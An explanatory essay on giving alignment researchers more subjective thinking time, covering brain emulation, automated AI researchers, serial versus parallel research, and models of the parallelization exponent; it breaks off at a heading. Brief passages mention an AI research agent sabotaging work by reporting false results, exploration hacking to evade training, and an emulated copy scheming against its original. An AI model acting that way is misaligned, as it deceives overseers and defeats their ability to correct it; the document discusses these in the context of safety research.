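# Faster thinking for alignment researchers: what it could buy before advanced AI arrives, and what limits it

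## What does it mean to give researchers more subjective time?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Many alignment researchers want the main problems solved before the arrival of advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and these researchers doubt that the remaining years will be enough. The familiar remedies are to delay advanced AI or to hire more researchers. Another proposal, with roots in the early 1990s, is to speed up the thinking of existing researchers.

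Chip factories, budgets and competition between companies largely decide when advanced AI arrives, and all of these run on the calendar. How much thought goes into alignment before that day depends on the calendar too, but also on how fast the thinkers think. Calendar time is time as clocks in the outside world measure it. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind gets through, measured in the time an ordinary human would need for it. The speed factor, written s, links the two:

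subjective time = s × calendar time

An unaided human has an s of about 1. If advanced AI is three calendar years away and a researcher thinks at s = 10, she does thirty years of thinking before it arrives, which is most of a career.

Much larger values appear in the literature. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mind at s = 10,000 writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at s = 1,000,000 doing a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage. The arithmetic is roughly right, since four hours times 10,000 is about four and a half years, and eight hours times 1,000,000 is a little over 900 years. But both examples assume that the mind needs nothing from the outside world while it works, which is more plausible for a thesis in pure mathematics than for one in chemistry.

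### Felt time, thinking speed and output

"Subjective time" is a slightly misleading name, because philosophers often use it for how long a period feels. Felt duration is hard to study. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis on time and wellbeing, points out that human reports of altered duration come mostly from drug use, dreams and near-death experiences, where the narrator is not very reliable. For research, it hardly matters whether these reports are accurate. Suppose a drug makes one hour feel like ten. A researcher who takes it reads as many pages and tests as many ideas in that hour as she would have without it, so her s is still 1.

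A mind that processes faster would help. The same thesis illustrates this with a mind that exists as a computer program and is run at a higher speed. Every step of thinking and reacting speeds up by the same factor, so the mind goes through an identical stream of thought in less clock time. The thesis has to assume that such a program could be conscious, since its subject is welfare. The case for faster research doesn't need that assumption, because a program that feels nothing can still prove a theorem sooner.

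A laboratory can produce more each year by hiring staff, without anyone in it thinking faster. Ten researchers working for three years put in thirty person-years, the same as one researcher at s = 10 over the same period, but none of the ten has thought about anything for longer than three years. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once would probably be only a little faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement one another. The notes also describe companies, governments and academic fields as slow-moving compared with the people in them, however much they produce in total.

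So thinking speed and group output can each move research forward, by different means, and felt duration cannot.

### Three routes to a higher speed factor

The oldest idea is to run human minds on computers. A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, building one requires recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and modelling it digitally from those data. The first emulations of simple animals such as fruit flies or fish larvae may be possible within years, according to the essay, but emulating a human is a far larger job. Once an emulation exists, its speed depends on how much money is spent on running it. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running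 twice as fast as another needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. According to the website of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, cost stays proportional to speed over a factor of a million or more in either direction. If that is right, one emulation at s = 10 needs about as much computing power as ten at s = 1, so a funder can choose between a faster researcher and a bigger team.

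Enhancing living researchers with drugs, gene editing or brain implants avoids the problem of simulating a brain but keeps the brain's hardware, which severely limits speed. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's estimate that digital components can be ten million times faster than neurons, though a mind built from them would not be sped up by that much, since a simulation may need many operations for each event in a neuron. An enhanced human would therefore mostly think better, with little change in raw pace. Better thinking can still count as subjective time under the definition above. If she reaches in one year what an ordinary colleague would have reached in three, her s for that piece of work is 3. This measure doesn't work for an idea the colleague would never have had, and according to the reading-group notes, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by a number.

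The remaining route is to hand the research to AI systems. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and evaluates alignment experiments with little human help. Like an emulation, it is software that its owners can copy and move to faster hardware, but it does not depend on advances in neuroscience. How fast it could become is conjecture. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that the laws of physics permit minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, if not millions or billions. That claim is about physical limits and is little evidence of what engineers could build this decade.

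Emulated researchers are supposed to be easier to trust than AI systems doing the same work. AI systems that do alignment research are among the things alignment research is meant to make trustworthy, while an emulated person starts with a person's values. For this reason, the 2023 discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, about a plan to emulate human researchers and run them faster, suggests that an emulation might come with a better guarantee than a language model. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* goes further and treats the fast copy of a scanned person as an existence proof that a more capable mind can share a less capable one's goals, though it grants that a copy might scheme against an original who mistreated it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, however, finds that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. It sees most of the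 value of investing in them early in a scenario it considers unlikely, where a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. The sceptical view is stronger on timing. The case for trusting an emulation seems strongest when the copy is made and weaker as the copy lives through more subjective time.

Each of these routes differs from giving a researcher a good assistant. Suppose a researcher spends half her working week on code and literature searches and half on hard thinking. An assistant that does the first half instantly doubles the time she has for thinking, and perhaps her output. A question that needs five years of her full attention would then take five years instead of ten. However good the assistant becomes at those tasks, the question will never take less than five years, because she still thinks at s = 1. At s = 10 it would take six months. Assistants can still help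 a lot. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* observes that if the hard step in a project comes up a few times a week, automating everything around it might let it come up a few times a day. The distinction blurs once the assistant also does the hard thinking, because the AI is then doing the fast thinking while the human reads its results at normal speed.

### Where the idea comes from

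Early writing on fast minds was about uploads, an older word for emulations, rather than alignment. In *Lillipution Uploads*, a message to an online forum on nanotechnology, Hanson (1992) remarked that an uploaded brain on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than ordinary people. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that uploads running at different speeds would drift apart in subjective age and experience, and that the world and its computers would seem slow to a fast upload. He added that a large speed factor might not be worthwhile at first, because most co-workers would be ordinary humans and most physical processes would be set up for human speeds. An early mailing-list post, *advantages of uploading*, described a more severe version of the problem, in which a super-fast mind that needs to do experiments will wait subjective centuries for them to finish.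 At s = 1,000,000, a one-hour experiment would last 114 subjective years.

Anna Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, connected fast minds to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is close to what "advanced AI" means here. One of her arguments was that emulations running at high subjective speeds would provide far more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, which would favour deep theoretical understanding over brute-force computation in designing later AI systems. Faster hardware normally allows bigger AI experiments, while the researchers think no faster. Emulated researchers would speed up along with the hardware, so computers would stop getting faster relative to their thinking.

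In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon assumed that the United States had been four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. She calculated that if the leader of an AI race had the same lead and could run emulations at a thousand times human speed, the emulations would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. This assumes that they would stay productive for that long. Hanson had already warned that an upload might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. Restarting the upload from a saved copy would avoid the decay, but it would lose whatever it had learned since the copy was saved, unless it had left good notes.

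In his book, Bostrom then named the general idea *speed superintelligence*, a system that does what a human mind does, only much faster. He listed it alongside collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

How much alignment writers care about faster thinking depends on how much thinking they believe the problem needs. If five more years would be enough, a speed factor of 10 is useful but not essential. Some think the problem needs decades or centuries of subjective time, which no ordinary research programme could fit in before a deadline that may be only years away. Extra time alone might not be enough. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, guesses that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough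 to align artificial superintelligence (ASI), but that three hundred years of theory without the chance to try and fail would very likely end in the wrong answer. On that view, a large s would provide the missing time but not the retries.

### Serial and parallel work

If the problem needs centuries of thought, a thousand people might be able to supply them in one year, depending on how the work can be divided.

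Some work is parallel, meaning that people or AI copies can divide it up and do it at the same time. If one person needs ten hours to search a field for a lost key, ten people can each take a strip and finish in about an hour, because no strip depends on what the others turn up. Other work is serial, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, nobody can start on the seventh clue before someone has read the sixth, so ten people take as long as one. A person who is ten times as fast would finish either job in a tenth of the time one ordinary person needs.

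Most research includes some work that can be divided among people and some in which each step depends on the last. Running the same test on forty AI models is work that can be divided. The theoretical part may be closer to the second kind. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* starts from the view of Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who compares this theoretical work to Einstein's general relativity, the kind of result that seems to need one person thinking for years in a row.

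The boundary between serial and parallel work can move. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. Its example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can make productive use of more computing power at once. In the treasure hunt, if ten people work out that the clues and the chest are all in the same park, they can split up and search the park for the chest instead of following the clues in order.

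## Which alignment work needs consecutive years rather than more people?

Soares has a toy model in which a field has plenty of researchers and still runs out of time. He supposes that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of alignment research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks a more realistic version is 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job properly half of the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 consecutive years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but hiring more people won't finish any of them in less than 25 years.

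If advanced AI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. If it then comes two years sooner, each of the four chunks is a year short. The field may have done 996 of its 1,000 person-years by then, but in the model it still fails. Soares calls the loss of those two years a "death sentence", even if the field gets all 900 person-years of the other work done as a result. He was answering researchers who justify work on more powerful AI by saying it helps alignment. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about economic growth.

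Faster thinking changes the result. At s = 5, a 25-year chunk takes five calendar years, provided that it consists only of thinking. More generally, a chunk that needs L years of thought fits into T calendar years if

s ≥ L / T

With 24 years left, a researcher who thinks 5% faster than normal would make up for the two lost years. With three years left, she would have to think more than eight times as fast as normal. If five of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments, the chunk would still take nine years at five times normal speed (s = 5). Even without any waiting, four chunks that had to be done one after another would take 20 years at that speed.

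Soares made the numbers up, and he grants that his real picture of the field is more complicated. The model is also more all-or-nothing than research usually is, since a theory that is 24/25 finished may already be useful. But the conclusion depends mostly on the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in alignment. If that chain takes ten years, losing two years out of 26 does no harm. So it matters a good deal which work has long chains.

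### From watching models to finding concepts

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is many people studying the mind of an AI. If developers built systems whose workings people could follow, and had good tools for looking inside them, many researchers could each examine a different behaviour and pool their findings. He doubts the field will get that far, but if it does, he can imagine most of the human-years in alignment going into this kind of study.

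Soares's clearest example of serial work is the theory of minds and of optimization, which is how a system steers towards a goal. Researchers in these areas often lack the concepts they need to state the problem, and they can't divide a concept among themselves before anyone has formed it. Much current work falls between this and work that is easy to divide. As a rule of thumb, Soares expects work to divide well when it is close to observing how today's systems behave, and badly when it depends on having a good theoretical framework.

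*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a January 2026 post about which research to give to AI agents, divides the field in much the same way. Its examples of parallel work include model psychology and AI control, which tries to keep an AI from doing damage even if it tries to. In both, people can start a new project without waiting for someone else's results or knowing much about them. Its examples of serial work include agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and ontology identification (working out how an AI's internal concepts correspond to human ones). According to the post, these areas have a central obstacle that researchers cannot split up, for instance because they do not understand it well enough. If that is the reason, researchers could divide some of this work once they understand the obstacle better.

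The same post distinguishes the number of pieces of work from how long each one takes. Fifty teams can build fifty training environments at once, but each environment still takes a while. Similarly, Soares's 900 parallel person-years would take at least five years no matter how many people worked on them.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, includes both work that more people can speed up and work that needs consecutive years. Once researchers have a method, a hundred of them can apply it to a hundred parts of a network at once. Finding the method may take a series of results that each build on the last, starting with how best to interpret the transformer, the design behind current language models.

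### Would fast thinkers still need successors?

One way Soares describes conceptual progress is as years of solitary work, like Einstein's or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. General relativity took Einstein about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. At five times the speed (s = 5), the same thinking would have taken him about 19 months.

The other way is slower because it depends on a new generation of researchers. Soares argues that a technical field often grows up around subtly wrong concepts, and that the people who built it are too committed to those concepts to replace them. Their students learn enough of the technical machinery to understand the problem and are young enough to approach it differently. He sees this pattern in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, and quotes Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth gains acceptance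 because its opponents eventually die. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he thinks five years will not be enough however many people join, and he considers even 25 years fast.

A higher speed factor would partly help, because students could learn the machinery sooner, and three rounds that would take 25 years at normal speed might take five at s = 5. But a fast thinker also ages in subjective time. After three calendar years at s = 10, a 30-year-old has the habits of a 60-year-old, and perhaps a 60-year-old's attachment to the ideas she began with. Speeding up people already in the field could therefore produce thirty years of work within the wrong framework.

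Emulations offer a possible way around this. A laboratory could keep a copy of a researcher from before she chose her approach, show it the evidence without the old conclusions, and let it start again. The copy would still have her blind spots, so a substitute for new generations would need copies of many different people. Developers replace AI models quickly, but each new model learns from much of the same human writing and may pick up the same framings. *Which questions can’t we punt?*, a February 2026 essay on AI strategy research, raises the related worry that AI may be able to automate research within a fixed set of concepts before it becomes good at devising new ones. If alignment is similar, AI would speed up conceptual work last, even though that work most needs speeding up.

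Soares's history is not strong evidence that turnover is necessary, though. When physicists created quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, Werner Heisenberg was in his early twenties, but Erwin Schrödinger was 38. The time between two frameworks is also a poor measure of the thinking required, because it includes years when hardly anyone was working on the problem.

### Do good researchers stack?

Soares's second argument is that the most able researchers, those who can set their own direction, do not "stack". When such a person joins the field, she usually starts a new line of research and does little to speed up anyone else's. Ten of them would make ten attempts at the problem, each about as slow as before. For any one line of research, the parallelization exponent, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a team gains by growing, would therefore be close to zero.

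Ten attempts are still better than one. If each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

One suggestion from the alignment forums is to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and to expect about 1% of them to succeed. This relies on the fact that a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

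Soares can accept all of this because his worry is about time. The p in the formula has to be the chance of success before advanced AI arrives. If every line of research that could succeed needs 25 years and only ten are left, p is zero, and even a thousand teams have no chance of succeeding in time.

Whether extra attempts also save time depends on why a problem takes 25 years. Suppose it needs one lucky insight, which is equally likely to come to any researcher on any day, and a single researcher would take 25 years on average to have it. With ten independent researchers, the first would have it after two and a half years on average. But if the problem consists of 25 year-long steps, each building on the last, ten researchers need 25 years, just as one does. Real conceptual work presumably has some of both, and nobody has measured the proportions for alignment.

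The attempts also have to be independent, because a thousand teams that share a mistaken assumption are closer to one attempt than to a thousand. This is a reason to fund people who disagree with one another. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm* defends that practice on historical grounds, arguing that scientists have pursued several lines of research at once far more often than Thomas Kuhn's picture of one paradigm at a time suggests.

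Good researchers may also fail to work together well simply because the field is small. One contributor to the forum discussion guessed, from experience in academia, that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an approach and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so at those odds there would probably be no match among them. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, about 5 to 25 of which should be matches. If the guess is roughly right, collaboration could seem to add little in a field of ten people but more in a field of a hundred.

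### Can engineering and experiment take the place of theory?

Another reply is that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, and technology has advanced quickly in wartime, when governments put many engineers to work.

His defenders answer that alignment has not yet reached the stage where engineers could take over. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, an essay from 2013, describes progress as turning philosophical questions into mathematics, and then mathematics into working systems. According to the essay, people are fairly good at the second step but much worse at doing the first without leaving something out. One success it cites is Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, which holds that people who know they reason alike should cooperate because they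 will all reach the same decision. Researchers had mostly turned this idea into mathematics by 2013, about thirty years after Hofstadter proposed it. Few people worked on it in that time, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly a determined effort could go.

Soares's opponents can also argue that alignment doesn't need the theory. Developers might need only methods that work on present systems, without a full account of why they work. They would use the AI systems these methods work on to help extend the methods to slightly more capable systems, and repeat. Nobody would then have to finish a piece of work that takes 25 consecutive years. People who hold this view often add that humans reason badly from first principles and need to see what real systems do. Each extension must be ready before the more capable system exists, so the plan depends on AI improving gradually or on developers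 agreeing to wait.

Soares expects at most a handful of years between the first weak forms of advanced AI and the end of the time available. Some people hope that the best minds will turn to alignment once there is a dangerous AI to study, fitting a great many researcher-years into that short period. Soares thinks this assumes that most of the remaining work can be done in parallel, which is the point in dispute.

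The growth of interpretability research gives some support to his caution. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* describes a large influx of researchers a few years ago, many of whom overrated how useful their work was. A method could produce interesting results by explaining 40–60% of some behaviour in a network, but the parts that matter for safety may lie in the last 1%. These researchers produced many findings without settling what they needed to measure. The field later corrected itself, at least partly because other researchers pushed back.

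That recovery also shows a weakness in Soares's division. Researchers have to see where the present concepts fail before they can know which ones are missing, and a broad experimental programme is a good way to find out. A field that put everyone on the theory might spend 25 years on the wrong part of it. I therefore expect some parallel work to shorten the serial work, even if it cannot replace it.

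### What "inherently serial" means in computing

Computer scientists have an exact definition of problems that extra workers cannot speed up. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) introduces it with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but a hard puzzle takes a long chain of steps that depend on earlier ones. Many easy puzzles may require as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but additional processors speed up only the easy ones.

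Formally, a problem with input size N is parallel if a circuit can solve it in a number of consecutive steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log N. The circuit's width must also grow no faster than a fixed power of N. For an input of a million items, log N (to base 2) is about 20, so a parallel problem might take 20² = 400 steps. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuit can solve it.

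One example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and uses eight simple rules to determine each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. Nobody knows a general way to find the millionth row without working through the rows before it. Most experts believe that some problems of this sort have no efficient shortcut, and Liu and colleagues assume this too, though nobody has proved it. More processors can sometimes make up for fewer steps, but the number required can grow exponentially and soon become impractical.

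Liu and colleagues argue that scaling up AI runs into the same limit, so progress on reasoning and decision-making needs more consecutive computation, not just more in total. They cite results from Aggarwal and Welleck on four sets of mathematics questions. With the same total amount of text to generate, language models did better with longer chains of reasoning than with a majority vote over several shorter attempts. This only partly resembles comparing one researcher who thinks for longer with a group of researchers, because a majority vote discards a correct answer that only one member finds, while a research field that can check a proof needs only one person to find it.

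The hypothesis applies to research as a whole only by analogy. Its definition covers families of problems that grow in size, and alignment is a single problem with no size to vary. The definition also describes the worst case. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is accurate enough, which might be sufficient for alignment.

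Research also differs from Rule 110, where the next step is always known and the only difficulty is the number of steps. A researcher usually has to search for the next step, and ten people can search in ten places. Liu and colleagues say that for the hardest search problems, the total amount of computation matters more than how much of it is consecutive. So a chunk of consecutive work like the one Soares describes is possible in principle, but no theorem gives its length.

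### Ways to divide theoretical work

Several proposals for speeding up theorists would remove interruptions without dividing up the chain of reasoning. A funder could pay for someone to cook for the researcher and mow her lawn, and keep tutors on call so that she can ask an expert instead of spending a month on textbooks. Einstein got this kind of expert help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who introduced him to the geometry that general relativity required. These measures save only the time she would otherwise spend on chores and on learning what others already know.

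UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a plan to divide the chain itself. Its alignment team sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system will not cause serious harm, to find the gaps in the argument. The team then tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and pays specialists from outside alignment to work on it.

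*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The proposed safeguard is debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers so that a human can judge work too difficult to check alone. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how the team breaks such a case into parts. Some people work on the rules of the debate, and others on keeping the model safe once it is in use or on exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain behaviours during training so that training cannot change them.

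The work can proceed in parallel because each group assumes that the others will succeed. A theorist can prove that honest debaters win under certain rules, assuming that training produces skilled debaters, while someone else tests that assumption. Mathematicians similarly prove theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the assumption turns out to be false, everything that depends on it may be lost. Somebody also has to find an overall argument worth dividing before the parallel work can start.

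Specialists seem willing to take part. UK AISI reports that its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced its first 60 grantees. Total funding was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The number of applicants shows that people were available to work in parallel, but it isn't evidence that their separate work will fit together.

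UK AISI itself expects some of the gains to come from better concepts. It cites entropy, which made information theory far more tractable, and suspects that AI security contains intuitive ideas that would do the same if someone formalized them mathematically. If so, one person's conceptual discovery could open up work for hundreds of people. Soares could agree, since those people would still have to wait for the discovery.

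This affects which work to begin first. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises researchers to postpone many questions about the later stages of AI until AI has made research capacity a hundred times greater. Its authors guess this might take five years, or anywhere from 1.5 to 15. They make an exception for how beings of vastly different scales could coexist in healthy ways, and want that work to start now because it may need new theory and a lot of serial time. In Soares's model, with advanced AI 26 years away, the five-year pieces of work could wait until year 21, while the 25-year pieces would have to start within the first year.

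## How does one faster researcher compare with many working at once?

Suppose a funder can either make one researcher think ten times as fast or hire nine more people like her. A simple formula for the pace of a research team helps to compare the two:

rate of progress ≈ s × N^λ

N is the number of researchers, s is their speed factor and λ is the parallelization exponent. One ordinary researcher working alone has a rate of 1.

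A team that reads, thinks and talks ten times as fast makes the same discoveries in a tenth of the time, unless it has to wait for something that has not sped up, such as an experiment.

Adding researchers speeds up progress less than an equal increase in one researcher's speed, because the extra people partly repeat one another's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same things twice, but a second copy of a blueprint adds almost nothing to the first. To account for this, the formula includes the assumption that every doubling of the team multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, 2^λ. Twice as many researchers progress twice as fast if λ is 1,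 and no faster if λ is 0.

| λ | 50 researchers equal one at | 1,000 researchers equal one at | Researchers needed to match one at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | s ≈ 5 | s ≈ 16 | 316 |
| 0.55 | s ≈ 9 | s ≈ 45 | 66 |
| 0.8 | s ≈ 23 | s ≈ 250 | 18 |

The last column is 10^(1/λ). At any λ below 1, the funder gets more from the faster researcher than from nine hires.

A laboratory that runs emulations would face this choice every time it bought computers. If the cost of an emulation is proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, a budget B pays for N = B/s emulations, and their rate of progress is

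s × (B/s)^λ = B^λ × s^(1−λ)

On a fixed budget, the rate of progress rises with s whenever λ is below 1. If the budget could run 100 emulations at human speed and λ is 0.55, a hundred emulations at s = 1 progress about 13 times as fast as one person, ten at s = 10 about 35 times as fast, and one at s = 100 a hundred times as fast. On these assumptions, the laboratory should run a few very fast emulations. It should stop increasing their speed once doing so uses disproportionately more of the budget, or once they spend most of their time waiting.

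### Is 0.4 too low?

In an online exchange about forecasting AI progress, one participant gave 0.4 as his median for λ, though he admitted that there is very little evidence to constrain it. He thought there might be some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Another participant found 0.4 very hard to believe, because it implies that a thousand researchers of average skill at OpenAI achieve no more than one of them would at 16 times normal speed. If λ is 0.2, one researcher at only four times normal speed would match the thousand.

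The same critic found a λ of 0.4 quite believable for a smaller change, where it implies that a thousand researchers are worth a hundred working 2.5 times as fast. His own median for such changes was about 0.55. Both of his reactions make sense if λ falls as a team grows. The first few people can each take an obviously separate problem, while the thousandth has to find something that nobody else is doing. In that case, no single exponent is right for the whole range from one researcher to a thousand, and the table above is least reliable for its largest teams.

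The critic then suspected that he and the other person were discussing different quantities. He had meant the loss from dividing the thinking among many researchers, while the other person's number seemed to also include shortages of computing power.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, keep these two losses apart. Their model of AI research has two inputs, labour and computing power for experiments, written C here. Leaving out a term for ideas getting harder to find, it comes to

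rate of progress ∝ (s × N^λ)^α × C^(1−α)

where α is the weight of labour. They set λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5. Thirty times as many researchers, with no more computing power, then progress 30^(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 2.8 times as fast. Researchers who think thirty times as fast progress 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times as fast. Doing both gives a factor of about 15, although the total labour has grown 900-fold.

An economist who measured only headcount and progress in this model would find an exponent of 0.3, the product of λ and α, and might mistake it for λ. Economists' estimates from real data carry the same risk, because equipment may not have grown in step with staff. The estimates also tend to be higher when research effort is measured by the number of research workers than when it is measured by the size of the population.

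The mix-up affects how much any extra labour is worth, but not how many additional researchers a given speedup is worth. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the shortage of computing power limits fast researchers and additional researchers alike, so a thousand people still equal one person thinking about 63 times faster (s = 1,000^0.6 ≈ 63). In alignment, this shortage should reduce the value of extra labour slightly for someone proving theorems and severely for someone who has to train large models.

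Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for their value of λ, but they do report what practitioners expect. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who imagined every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. The mean rose to 14 when the interviewer asked about each source of speed-up separately. The researchers thought computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. All of their guesses are far below 900, the product of the number of copies and their speed, but five people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen cannot settle the value of λ.

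### The slow corporations

Since nobody can yet observe a company with vastly faster staff, another approach is to imagine one with slower staff. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, describe three AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
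| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100s (a type of AI chip) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think at s = 50 for one calendar year. The companies have different numbers of chips so that each gets the same total, 10 million chip-years. For AutomatedCorp's researchers, experiments therefore take far longer relative to thinking than they do for people today.

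The argument first compares SlowCorp with NormalCorp. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff, a fiftieth of the time, and none of the best people. Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress by at least roughly ten times, and his best guess is about 20 times. A reader who agrees that SlowCorp would be severely hampered but expects little from AutomatedCorp has to explain why the present speed of human thought is special.

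Larger teams should lose more to duplicated work, so the design makes the second increase in staff bigger than the first. Staff numbers rise fivefold from SlowCorp's 800 to the middle company's 4,000, then fiftyfold to AutomatedCorp's 200,000. Greenblatt and Lifland estimate that this corresponds to a λ of about 0.7 for the first increase and about 0.3 for the second, so each multiplies effective labour by about three before differences in speed are counted.

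Their answer is close to what Davidson and Houlden's formula gives. With α at 0.5 and no change in ability, the step to AutomatedCorp speeds up progress by a factor of about 13 if λ is 0.3 and about 23 if λ is 0.6. Speed contributes a factor of seven in both cases, while the fiftyfold increase in staff contributes only 1.8 in the first and 3.2 in the second. The agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because both depend on judgement and the two groups know each other's work.

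Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. A week is an awkward unit for human work because people need days to get started. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that going from a week to a year probably helps more than going from a year to fifty. Losing a company's few best researchers may also hurt it more than gaining thousands of equally good ones would help. And companies may already have balanced staff against chips, as a farmer balances land against water. A hundredth of the usual water would ruin a wheat crop, but a hundred times as much would hardly improve it.

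Greenblatt doubts that the balance matters much. The computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve or so years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and labour and chips both remained useful throughout. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans. If they concluded that speeding up to human pace would not help much, they would be wrong. He argues that humans should expect a similar benefit from thinking faster themselves, unless they have a particular reason to think that returns diminish just above their own speed.

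Readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggested such reasons. One pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary large training run in its week. AI companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of people to chips, so a company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position would struggle at first. Over time, it would automate more of its experiments and find ways to train models in a day. The right comparison is a SlowCorp that has always had these constraints, which would be less hampered than the one most readers picture. This is a strong objection because it weakens the intuition the argument starts from, though the same reader could not say how fast the adapted SlowCorp would progress.

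Another reader argued that researchers are limited by the number of experiments they can run near the largest scale. That number has not grown with total computing power, because the largest models have grown too. On this view, the ten-million-fold increase does not show that researchers can always make use of a changed balance. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models, giving up perhaps four years of algorithmic progress in exchange for many more experiments near its chosen scale. The reader thought that could work, but doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on systems as small as GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

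Other readers raised objections that apply more to the number of researchers, 200,000, than to their speed. One warned that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Jonathan Mann, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, expected sharply diminishing returns because discovery often depends on conceptual steps that are hard to do in parallel. A reply to the first objection used λ = 0.4, which its writer called about the harshest penalty for parallel work he had heard of and believed came from studies of software engineering. Even then, having 50 times as many researchers would speed up research fivefold, on top of the gain from each thinking 50 times as fast.

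One suggested source of the disagreement is the shape of a field's tree of discoveries, in which each discovery builds on earlier ones. If the tree is deep and narrow, nobody can get around a slow step, so a large staff helps little. If it is wide, a company with enough resources can usually find another way. Speed may account for even more of the gain in alignment theory, if that field is deeper and narrower than the engineering AutomatedCorp does.

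### A ceiling on useful researchers

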